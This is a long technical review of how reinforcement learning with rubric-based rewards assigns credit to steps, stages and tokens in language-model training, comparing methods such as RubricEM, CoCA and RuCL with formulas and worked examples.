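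Removing either reward lowered performance on all three kinds of task, and removing the breakthrough reward lowered it more. Using the breakthrough reward alone (λ = 1) gave a score of 88.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0% using both. Rewarding first-time progress therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, with some help from the penalties and repeated credit.

TRCA's results look much better than those of the crude step rule that badly hurt GRPO on the same benchmark. Unlike that rule, TRCA doesn't reward an action just for being valid, and it doesn't compare a search with a purchase. Either difference could explain the improvement, but no experiment tests them separately.

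### Grading by stage

Programs can check items in ALFWorld because the environment replies in a regular format and the same situations recur. Neither is true of research reports. After a few searches, two agents working on the same question have read different sources, and deciding whether a source was worth reading takes judgment.

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes attempts comparable by requiring the agent to plan, research, review its evidence and answer, in that order. The agent marks the start and end of each stage with tags. Qwen3-8B learned this format from about 11,000 examples written by Gemini-3.1-Pro. During reinforcement learning, a judge, Gemini-3-Flash, compares the attempts at a question and writes criteria for each stage. It then reads each finished attempt and gives every stage a score from 0 to 1. The agent also writes itself a checklist while planning.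 The judge may take ideas from this checklist but does not grade by it, so the agent can't raise its score simply by writing an easy one.

A stage's return adds the scores of later stages to its own:

$$G_k=R_k+\sum_{j>k}\lambda_{k,j}R_j$$

Here *R*ₖ is the score of stage *k*, and λₖⱼ is a weight that sets how much credit stage *k* gets for the later stage *j*. (It is unrelated to TRCA's λ.) The choice of weights matters, as two invented attempts show:

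| Attempt | Plan | Research | Review | Answer | Return of plan, weights 0.5 | Return of plan, weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.55 | 2.60 |

Raising the weights from 0.5 to 1 switches training from favoring X's plan, which the judge scored higher, to favoring Y's plan, which led to better work. The program normalizes each stage's returns across the group. All the tokens that the policy writes in one stage get the same advantage, as *Dr.Credit* (2026) also describes.

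The judge reads the finished attempt before it scores the plan, so a good answer could inflate the plan's score. The plan would then be rewarded twice, through its own score and through the credit for the answer. Li and colleagues tested the scoring with the answer masked and describe the stage scores as stable. They also prove that stage credit is closer to ideal credit than a final reward alone if the information the stage scores add outweighs the judge's errors. The proof covers advantages before normalization, and checking its condition requires knowing the ideal credit.

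After 1,400 training steps, the agent averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks of long research answers, up from 49.2 before reinforcement learning. *DR Tulu* (2025), an agent of the same size whose judge grades only the final response, averaged 53.6 after 1,900 steps but scored slightly higher on HealthBench (50.2 to 49.3). Stage credit is only part of the difference, since the two agents learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues also trained theirs to write reflections on its attempts, which later attempts could reuse.

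In a controlled comparison that better isolates stage grading, Li and colleagues trained four versions of a model from the same checkpoint for 600 steps and tested each on 100 questions per benchmark. Stage grading and reflection training each improved the average over grading the answer alone, and the two together did best. But stage grading changes two things at once, because the judge assesses more of the work and the program applies its verdicts to different tokens. A further version could separate these effects by averaging the four stage scores into one total and applying it to the whole attempt. That run would take about eight days on 16 H100 processors.

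### Writing new criteria at every step

*ARCO* (2026) generates criteria for each step instead of fixing items or stages in advance. It trains an agent that answers questions by searching a set of paragraphs. After each action, a second language model, the rubric model, uses the question, the history and the action to write three criteria for that step. A small network then converts the rubric model's internal activations into a score for each criterion, and the mean of these scores is the step's reward. Training uses these rewards only from a set epoch (pass through the training examples) onward, and the rubric model continues to train alongside the agent.

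ARCO's rubric model writes its criteria after seeing the action, so they can suit situations that a prewritten library doesn't cover. This also makes scores harder to compare than in RubricEM, which applies one set of criteria to all the attempts at a question. Under ARCO, two agents that act differently in the same situation may be judged by different criteria, and the higher score may go to the one with the easier criteria. The written criteria also don't fully explain the score, which comes from activations rather than from a verdict that a person could read and dispute.

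### Grading before the end

A rubric can also score an unfinished attempt. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut coding attempts off at a fixed turn and use a rubric to predict which would have passed the tests. Before training, a teacher model writes the criteria for each task by comparing earlier attempts whose test results are known. It keeps a new criterion only if adding it makes the scores agree better with those results. During training, a judge grades the unfinished attempts without running any tests.

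Yao and colleagues show that the prediction can differ from the actual chance of success by any amount that is the same for the whole group, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. To limit magnified noise, the program does not divide by the standard deviation, and it discards a group if the judge cannot tell the attempts apart or if their scores are too close together.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B trained this way resolved 51.6% of issues, averaged over three train/test splits, compared with 49.7% when trained on complete attempts with test results. The early version used 52.7% fewer policy and judge tokens in total during training, but preparing the criteria required complete, tested attempts.

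The cheaper method kept up even though the rubric agreed with the tests on only about 60% to 65% of pairs of attempts, which is more informative than the small lead. Even a perfect forecaster would disagree with some test results, because an agent can still ruin a promising start. The remaining disagreement could come from mistakes by the judge or from good work that the tests did not reward.

### How many judge calls?

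Suppose a group has eight attempts of 30 steps each. A judge that grades each attempt once makes 8 calls, and a judge that grades every step makes 240. The approaches described so far lie between or outside these figures:

| Approach | Unit graded | Grader during training | Judge calls per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade per attempt | Attempt | Judge | 8 |
| RubricEM | Four stages | Judge | 9 |
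| DRACO | Attempt, with verdicts traced to steps | Judge | About 26 |
| Judge at every step | Step | Judge | 240 |
| ARCO | Step | Rubric model trained with the policy | 0, but 240 sets of criteria |
| TRCA | Step | Program | 0 |

RubricEM needs one call to write the criteria for all stages and one call per attempt to score them. The figure for DRACO scales its roughly 20 calls for six attempts up to eight attempts. All these counts assume that one call scores every criterion. If a judge made a separate call for each of ten criteria, 8 calls would become 80 and 240 would become 2,400. DR Tulu scores criteria separately, and Li and colleagues estimate that their judging costs 60% to 70% less than DR Tulu's, even though they grade four stages instead of one answer.

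Judging every step would take 384,000 calls over the 1,600 groups in DRACO's training run. At DRACO's average of about five cents per call, that would cost around $19,000, compared with about $640 for one call per attempt. Calls that cover only one step could be cheaper because the judge has less to read. But if each call includes the whole record up to that step, the judge reads 1 step, then 2, and so on up to 30. That adds up to 465 steps' worth of text per attempt, 15.5 times as much as reading the attempt once.

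TRCA's count of zero leaves out the work of writing the programs that fill in the blanks and extract the facts. Someone has to write them separately for each environment, and can do so only where the environment reports what happened in a form that a program can read. The methods with the lowest counts therefore suit simulated households and shops better than the open-ended tasks for which developers need rubrics most.

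### What the choice of step fixes in advance

How a trajectory is divided into steps determines which actions can get different credit. A research stage can include many searches, and RubricEM gives them all the same advantage, so a search that found the key source gets no more credit than one that found nothing. TRCA credits such actions separately, but it applies its advantage only to the command the agent sends to the environment, so the reasoning that led to the command gets no direct credit.

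The division also determines which comparisons are fair. TRCA treats two steps as comparable if certain fields match, such as the page type and selected options in WebShop. If these fields are too coarse, an agent can look better merely because it was in a better position, while fields that are too fine leave most steps with no match and therefore no step credit. RubricEM avoids the matching problem by having every agent go through the same four stages, but those stages must then fit both easy and difficult questions.

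If every step can earn a positive score, an agent can raise its total by taking more steps. An agent that averages 0.5 over 30 steps collects 15, while one that averages 0.9 over ten steps collects 9. TRCA caps the total breakthrough reward for each attempt, which removes most of this incentive to prolong the work. Scoring four stages per attempt instead of every step also removes it.

Stages can change how the agent works before any reward is given. When Li and colleagues only prompted Gemini-3.1-Pro, without training it, it did better on a benchmark of research reports using their four stages than using a looser format. Training with grades on the final answer alone also improved the agent more when it had first learned the staged format. Part of what looks like better credit assignment in a staged system may therefore come from better-organized work.

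### Valid routes that the checklist misses

Anyone who writes rewards for intermediate steps also has to guess which steps the agent will need. When the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, TRCA's list rewards an agent for searching, opening a result, reading a passage and then answering. It treats an answer without retrieved evidence as invalid, even though the agent's instructions allow it to answer at once if it has enough knowledge.

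With budgets of 1 again, and ignoring the discount, an agent earns 1.6 in step rewards for the full search, even if it then gives the wrong answer. An agent that answers correctly from memory earns only 0.96, which is 1 for the outcome minus 0.04. The separate outcome advantage still favors the correct answer. A developer may well want every answer to rest on a source, in which case the search is part of the goal, but otherwise the checklist penalizes a good shortcut.

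The pencil task contains a less obvious example. Its list of relevant places consists of the desk, the side table and the first drawer, which are exactly the places that the successful agent in the example visits. An agent earns nothing from that item for going to the shelf, where it might sensibly look, or to the second drawer, which would do just as well as the first. Zhang and colleagues state that they build the items without using successful attempts, so the match may be a coincidence, but it still puts an agent with a different plan at a disadvantage.

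An ordered checklist makes the problem worse. Suppose a software agent earns credit for reproducing a bug, finding the faulty line, editing it and re-running the tests, and each item counts only if the earlier ones are met. The bug report includes an error message that names the faulty line, so one agent edits that line without reproducing the bug, and the tests pass. It has met three of the four items but gets no checklist credit because it skipped the first. Another agent completes all four items, but its fix fails the tests. If the tests and the checklist each contribute half of the reward, both agents get 0.5. Without the ordering, the successful agent would get 0.875. Even with the ordering, a margin like SWE-TRACE's would keep the successful agent ahead.

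Chen and colleagues class *AutoRubric-R1V* (2025) among the rubrics that judge intermediate steps with yes-or-no criteria. It takes its checkpoints from solutions that worked, so the checklist describes at least one workable route. But if all the collected solutions to a geometry problem use similar triangles, a correct proof with coordinates will miss their checkpoints. The policy is also likely to find such unusual solutions late in training, after the checklist is complete. *SCRIBE* (2026) instead matches steps to prototypes of subgoals, which should tolerate a different order, but a step unlike any prototype would still have no suitable criterion.

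Developers can reduce the risk of penalizing sound but unfamiliar approaches by scoring against several alternative checklists and counting the best match, or by ignoring missed checkpoints whenever a verifier confirms the result. The second method doesn't work for research reports and other tasks without a verifier, where a judge would have to recognize that an unfamiliar approach was sound.

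## Can credit be sent to individual tokens?

A medical answer has no tool calls or tagged stages to divide it into steps, and a single sentence can meet one criterion while failing another, so the training program has to assign credit to individual tokens. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) first calculates how much each criterion adds to or subtracts from the answer's advantage, then looks for the tokens that should receive that amount.

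### Splitting the advantage by criterion

The first half needs only arithmetic. CoCA uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. Because the score is a weighted sum of verdicts, its distance from the mean is a sum too, with one signed part per criterion:

$$A_i=\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)}{W}$$

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the verdict on criterion *j* for answer *i*, *c̄*ⱼ is the criterion's pass rate in the group, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and *W* is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. The identity requires the reward to be a sum, so it does not hold for a reward with a gate on essential criteria.

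The table splits the advantages of the four answers to the bicarbonate question, whose four criteria had equal weight. The parts are in sixteenths of a point to avoid fractions.

| Answer | Right formula | Calculation shown | Partial correction explained | About 150 mEq recommended | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| B | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −2 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
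| D | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +4 |

B and C have the same total but different parts. C earns +3 for the safe dose, the largest credit in the table, because no other answer recommended it.

Ordinary training adds the parts and gives every token the sum, so opposite parts can cancel, as they do for B and C, and any difference between tokens is lost. In Proposition 1 of *CoCA*, Zhu and colleagues compare this with an ideal allocation that would give each criterion's credit to the right tokens. The squared error per token is the variance of the ideal credit across the answer, added up over the criteria. Wherever a token's ideal credit has the opposite sign to the total, training pushes that token the wrong way, as it does with the correct formula in answer A.

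Such conflicts are common. In CoCA's training data, at least one criterion's contribution had the opposite sign to the answer's advantage in 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of science answers. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because an answer counts even if only one minor criterion conflicts.

### Training a model to find the tokens

The judge has already returned the verdicts, so the split takes almost no extra work. Finding the relevant tokens is harder. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to find them in tasks with explicit constraints such as "do not use the word 'ride'". The discriminator reads the prompt, one constraint and the answer, and gives each token a relevance *p* between 0 and 1. It learned from answers in which a strong language model had marked the relevant passages. Answers that broke a constraint came from a model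 that either rewrote a good answer with as few changes as possible or answered without seeing the constraint.

During training, token *t* gets a reward for each constraint *k*:

$$r_{k,t}=v_k\,p_{k,t}$$

where *v*ₖ is +1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and −1 if it does not. The program standardizes these rewards over the tokens of the answer, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then averages them over the constraints and adds half of the result to the answer's ordinary advantage.

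This differs from CoCA's split in two ways that could cause trouble. The sign *v*ₖ does not depend on the rest of the group, so a constraint that every answer satisfies keeps producing token credit. Standardizing also enlarges small differences. In one of the paper's examples, an answer began with "Answer:" instead of the required "My Answer:", and the discriminator assigned almost no relevance to any token. The published formula would scale the tiny remaining differences up to the size of a clear signal.

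The method still improved the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The untrained model averaged 53.7% over four instruction-following benchmarks. Training with a reward given only when every constraint was satisfied, spread evenly over the tokens, raised this to 59.4%, and the discriminator raised it to 61.0%. A discriminator trained on cruder annotations reached only 59.3%, no better than even spreading. Random token weights gave 52.9%, below the untrained model. Compared with even spreading, badly placed credit can therefore lose more (6.5 points) than the better discriminator gained (1.6 points). Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time.

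### Using the policy's own predictions

CoCA finds the tokens relevant to a criterion without an extra model. After the policy has written an answer, CoCA adds one criterion to the prompt and runs the same answer through the policy again. At each position, it compares the policy's next-token predictions with and without the criterion. If they differ a lot, CoCA treats that position as relevant to the criterion.

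The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, *d*, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The program turns it into weights that average 1 over the *T*ᵢ tokens of the answer, and uses them to distribute each criterion's part:

$$\omega_{ij,t}=T_i\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ij,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{ij,u}}},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=A_i+\sum_{j\in S_i}A_{ij}\,(\omega_{ij,t}-1)$$

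A larger β concentrates the credit on fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues set it to 5 for medicine and 3 for science, so one token can receive at most 32 times as much of a criterion's credit as another in medicine, and 8 times as much in science. To save computation, they limit the set *S*ᵢ to the two criteria with the largest parts, positive or negative. Credit from the other criteria is still spread evenly across the tokens.

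For answer C, the two criteria are the missing formula (−3) and the safe dose (+3). Suppose the answer has 100 tokens, and that the policy's predictions change most near the opening when it sees the formula criterion, and most at the recommendation when it sees the dose criterion. With weights chosen for illustration, the advantages are as follows, again in sixteenths:

| Part of answer C | Tokens | Weight for formula | Weight for dose | Advantage per token |
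|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, where the formula belonged | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| Dose recommendation | 20 | 0.5 | 3 | +7.5 |
| Everything else | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean is still zero, but training now reinforces the safe dose and discourages an opening without the formula. DRACO could not do this because it divides one total among the steps, and the total here is zero.

### What CoCA gained

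Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 400 steps on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with a separate policy for each field. They tested the policies on seven benchmarks. The table includes variants of CoCA that assign credit differently.

| Training | Mean of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Plain rubric total | 60.3% |
| Rubric-conditioned self-distillation | 50.4% |
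| Plain total and self-distillation | 56.7% |
| CoCA | 64.5% |
| CoCA, same token weights for every criterion | 61.7% |
| CoCA, token weights shuffled within each answer | 53.1% |
| CoCA, log-probability ratio instead of divergence | 54.2% |

CoCA's gain over the plain total, which the abstract gives as "+4.2%", is 4.2 percentage points, or 7% relative. The gain is well supported. Over three training runs, the standard deviation of the mean score was 0.17 points for CoCA and 0.24 for the plain total. CoCA still led by 3.4 points when a different judge regraded the same answers, and by 3.8 and 2.8 points on two multiple-choice tests, where scores depend little on a judge. But the size of the gain depends on the model. CoCA led by 4.1 points with Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 with Olmo3-7B.

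The shuffled version is the kind of control that DRACO's experiments lacked. It keeps the same set of token advantages in each answer but assigns them to the wrong positions, and the policy ends up worse than before training. The version with shared weights redistributes the total advantage and gains 1.4 points over spreading it evenly. Treating the criteria separately adds the other 2.8 points.

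The variant with the log-probability ratio did almost as badly as shuffling. It gives more weight to a token if the criterion made that particular token more likely. In an answer that fails the criterion, the weights therefore direct the most blame at the tokens that the criterion favors, which may explain the result. The divergence avoids this because it depends only on the text before a position and is the same whichever token comes next. It can make the push for a criterion stronger or weaker at that position, but only the verdicts decide which tokens training favors there. (This is not exact, because the sum in the denominator of the weights depends on the whole answer.)

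CoCA's extra runs through the policy lengthened each training step by only 3.8%. On the medical validation questions, it took 12 hours of training to pass the best score that training on the plain total reached in 35 hours. CoCA's medical answers became much longer than those of the model trained on the plain total, so some of the gain on the medical rubrics may come from covering more points. In science, its answers were shorter in the second half of training and still scored higher.

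### Why copying a better-informed model can lower the reward

Self-distillation also uses the policy's predictions with the rubric in view, but it trains the policy to match them at every token without seeing the rubric. The predictions come from a copy of the policy, called the teacher. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) argues that this preserves detail that would be lost in a single number. The method also needs no judge during training. The teacher can perform far better than the policy. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78% when the model could see the rubric.

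Yet in Zhu and colleagues' test, self-distillation lowered the score on all seven benchmarks, and adding it to the plain total cost 3.6 points. Their Proposition 2 shows how this can happen. Consider a single choice of the next token, where the policy has probabilities *p*, the teacher has probabilities *q*, and *R* is the reward for each token. After a small matching step of size η, the expected reward changes by approximately

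$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{p}\!\left(R,\ \log\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

The reward rises only if the tokens that the teacher favors more than the policy does tend to be better, with each token weighted by how often the policy chooses it. A teacher with a higher average reward than the policy does not guarantee this. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three tokens. The last column shows the policy after one matching step with η = 0.1.

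| Token | Reward | Policy | Teacher | Policy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.4% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.7% |
| Worst | 0 | 50% | 65% | 54.9% |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.257 |

The teacher does better because it chooses the best token more often. But the policy rarely chooses that token, so a small step adds little to the token's probability. Most of the probability that the middling token loses goes to the worst one.

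The example shows that a small distillation step can lower the policy's reward, even though copying the teacher completely would raise it to 0.325. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the teacher is the current policy with the rubric added, so the target changes with every update. Rezaei and colleagues freeze the teacher and limit how much a single token can contribute to the loss. Averaged over four models, their method gained 6.1 points on medical benchmarks and 4.9 on science benchmarks, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with a judge.

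*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) uses a similar limit with a frozen or slowly changing teacher, and its method scores higher than GRPO on HealthBench with three models. But the GRPO baseline was weak. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO lowered the score from 14.1% to 11.6%, while distillation raised it to as much as 21.3%. Both papers report the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline.

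*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that distillation from a rubric-informed teacher scored lower than direct training on rubric rewards on all three of its benchmarks. It proposes distilling first, then training on rewards. The collapse to 50.4% therefore reflects one self-distillation setup, and nobody has yet compared moving and frozen teachers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

### Adding a change in log-probability to the advantage

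In *Using Experience Twice*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the rubric's effect directly into the advantage. They train agents on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. For each task, the policy reads its own eight attempts and writes four alternative rubrics about how to do the work. A fixed judge scores the attempts against all four, and the program keeps the rubric whose scores best match the attempts' ranking by reward.

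The program then shows the policy this rubric, *B*, and measures how the log-probability of each token *y* it wrote changes:

$$\Delta_{i,t}=\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid B,\text{context})-\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid\text{context}),\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=A_i+\alpha\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

With α at 0.01, a token that becomes twice as likely gains 0.007, and one that becomes half as likely loses the same amount. The success rates, in percent, were:

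| Model and task | GRPO | With the token correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 55.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 66.2 | 77.1 |

Wu and colleagues' method has no separate imitation loss, so it may seem to avoid the objection in Proposition 2. But the mathematics is nearly the same. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might sample at one position, the correction contributes

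$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\Delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B\big)$$

where π_B is the policy with the rubric in view, held fixed during the update. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same loss that Zhu and colleagues minimize in self-distillation. At the start of each update, the correction is therefore a small step of imitation. In the three-token example, it would push the policy towards the worst token, as self-distillation does.

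The correction is small and the agent's ordinary advantage still rewards success, which reduces the risk without removing it. Reversing an advantage of −1 would require a token to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the correction is never the only signal in a group with mixed results. But Zhu and colleagues also gave self-distillation a weight of 0.01 when they combined it with the plain total, and it still lowered the score, though the two weights aren't directly comparable because they multiply different quantities.

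The choice of rubric is a further safeguard. On WebShop, picking one of the four rubrics at random gave the two models success rates of 59.6% and 69.9%, both between those of plain GRPO and the full method. However, a rubric can rank whole attempts correctly and still favor the wrong tokens within them, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When every attempt gets the same reward, the rubrics have no ranking to match, so this safeguard is missing in the groups where plain GRPO has no signal.

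The results so far thus don't show the problem described in Proposition 2, but the proposition still applies to the method in theory. There is also some doubt about what caused the gains. A correction ten times smaller also beat GRPO on WebShop, although at that size a doubling in probability changes a token's advantage by only 0.0007. Such small corrections could add up over thousands of tokens, or part of the gain could be variation between training runs, which Wu and colleagues do not report. Their table includes GRPO combined with self-distillation, which scored 32.0% on ALFWorld and 38.3% on WebShop with the smaller model. But they took those figures from another paper with its own evaluation protocol, so the large gap does not show that putting the rubric into the advantage is better than using a separate loss.

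### A changed prediction is not a cause

CoCA and the method from Wu and colleagues both depend on how the policy reacts to a rubric. This shows where the policy would write differently if given the criterion, but the judge's verdict may depend on something else. Wu and colleagues state that their log-probability gap "does not establish token correctness".

Zhu and colleagues tested whether CoCA's weights fall on words relevant to the criterion. For 1,000 pairs of a criterion and an answer, GPT-6 Astra marked the words that expressed or supported what the criterion was about, and the researchers checked a fifth of the annotations. The average divergence was higher on the marked words than on the rest in 988 pairs. It was at least twice as high in 47.0% of the medical pairs and 61.6% of the science pairs, so the difference is modest in many answers. The marks cover content related to the criterion,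 so they don't show which words decided the verdict. If an answer discusses a dose for three sentences and fails because of one wrong digit, all three sentences could be marked.

Their Proposition 3 guarantees that CoCA sends less credit to irrelevant tokens than even spreading does, but it assumes a known set of relevant tokens and requires β to be less than 8Δ/*b*². Here Δ is the gap between the average divergence on relevant and irrelevant tokens, and *b* is the range of divergences in the answer. If the range is close to its maximum of 0.69, the medical setting of β = 5 requires a gap of at least 0.30. The annotations support a positive gap, but Zhu and colleagues do not report whether it is large enough. CoCA could still work if β is above the limit, but the guarantee would not apply.

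Some tokens whose predictions change with the rubric have little to do with its content. *CriPO* (2026), a related method that corrects token advantages, also compares predictions under different rubric contexts. On medical questions, it picked out facts and numbers, but also formatting, connecting words and function words. A heading may deserve some credit if it leads the policy to include a required section, but the prediction for a function word may change simply because several words would fit there.

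Omissions are even harder to trace to individual tokens. Answer B never recommends a dose, so no token in it states the wrong one. Showing the policy the dose criterion might change its predictions at the end of the calculation, where a recommendation could follow, and in the opening sentence, where the policy could have stated one. CoCA would then assign blame to both places in proportion to the change, even if adding a sentence at the end would be enough for the judge to mark the criterion as met.

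The shuffling experiment shows that CoCA's positions are useful for learning, but not that they caused the verdicts. They may be useful partly because they mark places where the policy has a real choice of words. Testing for a cause would require changing the suspected tokens and rerunning the rest, as Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* does with steps. *CREDO* (2026) proposes a selective version for agents, which uses the rubric to predict the credit and replays part of the attempt to correct the prediction. Its estimate is right on average if the program can restore the earlier state exactly and samples the replays properly. No one has yet tested whether the corrected credit trains a better agent.

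## Should easy criteria count before hard ones?

A rubric curriculum changes the weights of the criteria during training, rather than dividing credit within an answer. Easy criteria usually count first. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easy examples before hard ones. A rubric curriculum can leave the questions unchanged, but the same answer may score well early in training and badly later, which doesn't happen when only the choice of questions changes.

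### How RuCL orders its criteria

*RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, on about 39,000 questions with known answers, many of them about diagrams and charts. It uses the same criteria for every question, which avoids having to write a rubric for each.

Gemini 3 Pro proposed 20 candidate criteria. The untrained model then answered 2,000 of the questions, and a judge decided whether each candidate applied to the question and, if so, whether the answer met it. Chen and colleagues dropped every candidate that applied to less than 99% of the questions, because a judge forced to give a verdict on an irrelevant criterion would record false failures. Six criteria remained, along with the correctness of the final answer, which a program checks. Chen and colleagues sorted the six by pass rate:

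| Criterion | What the judge checks | Pass rate before training | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity extraction | The reasoning looks at the right part of the image | 99.4% | Easy |
| Visual presence | Everything it mentions is in the image | 98.3% | Easy |
| Conclusion match | The final answer follows from the reasoning | 91.7% | Easy |
| Intent alignment | The response answers the exact question | 86.1% | Easy |
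| Step coherence | The steps follow without gaps or contradictions | 69.4% | Hard |
| Evidence grounding | Inferences rest on specific visual details | 68.6% | Hard |

The untrained model therefore already met the "hard" criteria more than two thirds of the time. The filter also removed some harder criteria. One was correct calculation, which applied to 83.9% of the questions, and the model met it in only 52.2% of those cases. DRACO's scoring could have kept this criterion, because it leaves inapplicable criteria out of an attempt's total.

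The reward is

$$r=0.7\,r_{\text{ans}}+0.3\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{\text{easy}}+\lambda\,\bar r_{\text{hard}}\big]$$

where *r*ₐₙₛ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other two terms are the average verdicts on the easy and hard criteria. The weight λ stays at zero until the average easy score has been at least 0.9 for 20 training steps in a row, a condition meant to prevent a few lucky batches from triggering the change. It then rises along an S-shaped curve to 1. At that point the easy criteria no longer count at all.

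The 0.7 for correctness works like SWE-TRACE's margin, because a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, however the judge scores the reasoning.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the schedule changes the reward. The model must find a triangle's side length. It uses the wrong area formula, gets an expression with an unknown, and then states the correct answer, 20, without deriving it. The judge passes this attempt on the three easy criteria about the image and the question, and fails it on conclusion match and both hard criteria. A sound solution would earn 1 throughout training. This attempt earns 0.925 before λ starts to rise and 0.70 once λ reaches 1, compared with 0.85 if all six criteria had equal weight. Early in training, the curriculum therefore penalizes faulty reasoning less than equal weights would.

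### Are hard criteria noisier?

Chen and colleagues justify the order with an argument about noise. They treat a verdict as a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability *p*, the pass rate, and divide its standard deviation by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}-1}$$

This relative noise grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. They conclude that criteria with low pass rates give unreliable gradients, and that training should start with criteria whose gradients are reliable.

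GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes most of the "reliable" signal from a criterion that 95% of attempts meet. What remains has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that meet the criterion, so the variance is the same at 95% as at 5%. A criterion that every attempt meets has no relative noise, yet the policy learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation leaves out baselines and normalization, but say that it applies analogously with them. The decomposition of the variance may carry over, but the ranking of criteria by relative noise does not.

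A more useful measure is how often a group contains both passes and failures. RuCL samples eight attempts per question. If each meets the criterion independently with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

| Pass rate | Relative noise (CV) | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 34% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.23 | 34% |
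| 99% | 0.10 | 8% |

A criterion that the model almost always meets is as uninformative as one it almost never meets. By this calculation, RuCL's two hard criteria would distinguish between attempts in about 95% of groups at the start of training, compared with 13% for visual presence and 5% for entity extraction. The first stage of the curriculum therefore excludes the two most informative criteria in the rubric.

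These percentages are upper limits, because pass rates vary between questions. A criterion that the policy always meets on half of the questions and never on the other half has a pass rate of 50% but no mixed groups. This helps to explain why *RuACT*, which also uses groups of eight, found that only about 39% of criterion checks were mixed. Even shifting weight towards the criteria that currently separate the attempts seems to bring little. In *RuACT*'s comparison, a method that does this averaged 57.28% over four benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.52% for ordinary GRPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, its lead was 0.23 points.

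The large weight on the answer weakens the first stage further. If the verdicts were independent, then at the pass rates before training the easy criteria would account for about 1% of the variance in the reward and the answer for the rest. With λ at 1, the hard criteria would account for about 7%. The rubric matters more in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because GRPO then magnifies the remaining differences.

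A better argument from noise for postponing very hard criteria is that judges tend to be lenient. With a judge as lenient as DRACO's policy was when it judged itself, about 85% of the passes on a criterion with a true pass rate of 5% would be false. At a true pass rate of 95%, only about 26% of the failures would be false. A pass on a very hard criterion is therefore much less trustworthy than a failure on a very easy one. But this argument applies to criteria that the policy almost never meets, and RuCL has none. RuCL's judge, with 235 billion parameters, is also far larger than its policy.

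### Do hard criteria depend on easy ones?

Chen and colleagues also give an argument for their order that does not depend on noise. They suggest that the criteria form a hierarchy, in which meeting the hard ones requires competence at the easy ones. For example, a model that looks at the wrong part of a diagram cannot ground its inferences in the right details. Training on the easy criteria first would then produce a policy that sometimes meets the hard ones.

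This can make a large difference when the policy lacks the easy skill. Suppose the policy meets an easy criterion in 20% of attempts, and meets a hard one in a quarter of those attempts and in no others. The hard criterion then has a pass rate of 5%, and about 34% of groups are mixed. If training raises the easy pass rate to 90%, the hard pass rate rises to 22.5% and the share of mixed groups to 87%, even though the policy has learned nothing about the hard criterion itself.

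In RuCL, however, the model had little easy skill left to learn. The two criteria that look most like prerequisites are about finding and describing the right things in the image, and the untrained model already met them at least 98% of the time. Even if the hard criteria depended completely on both, perfect perception would raise their pass rates only from about 69% to 71%. The other two easy criteria are about the final answer, so they are unlikely to be prerequisites for coherent reasoning. If anything, the reasoning has to reach a conclusion before an answer can follow from it.

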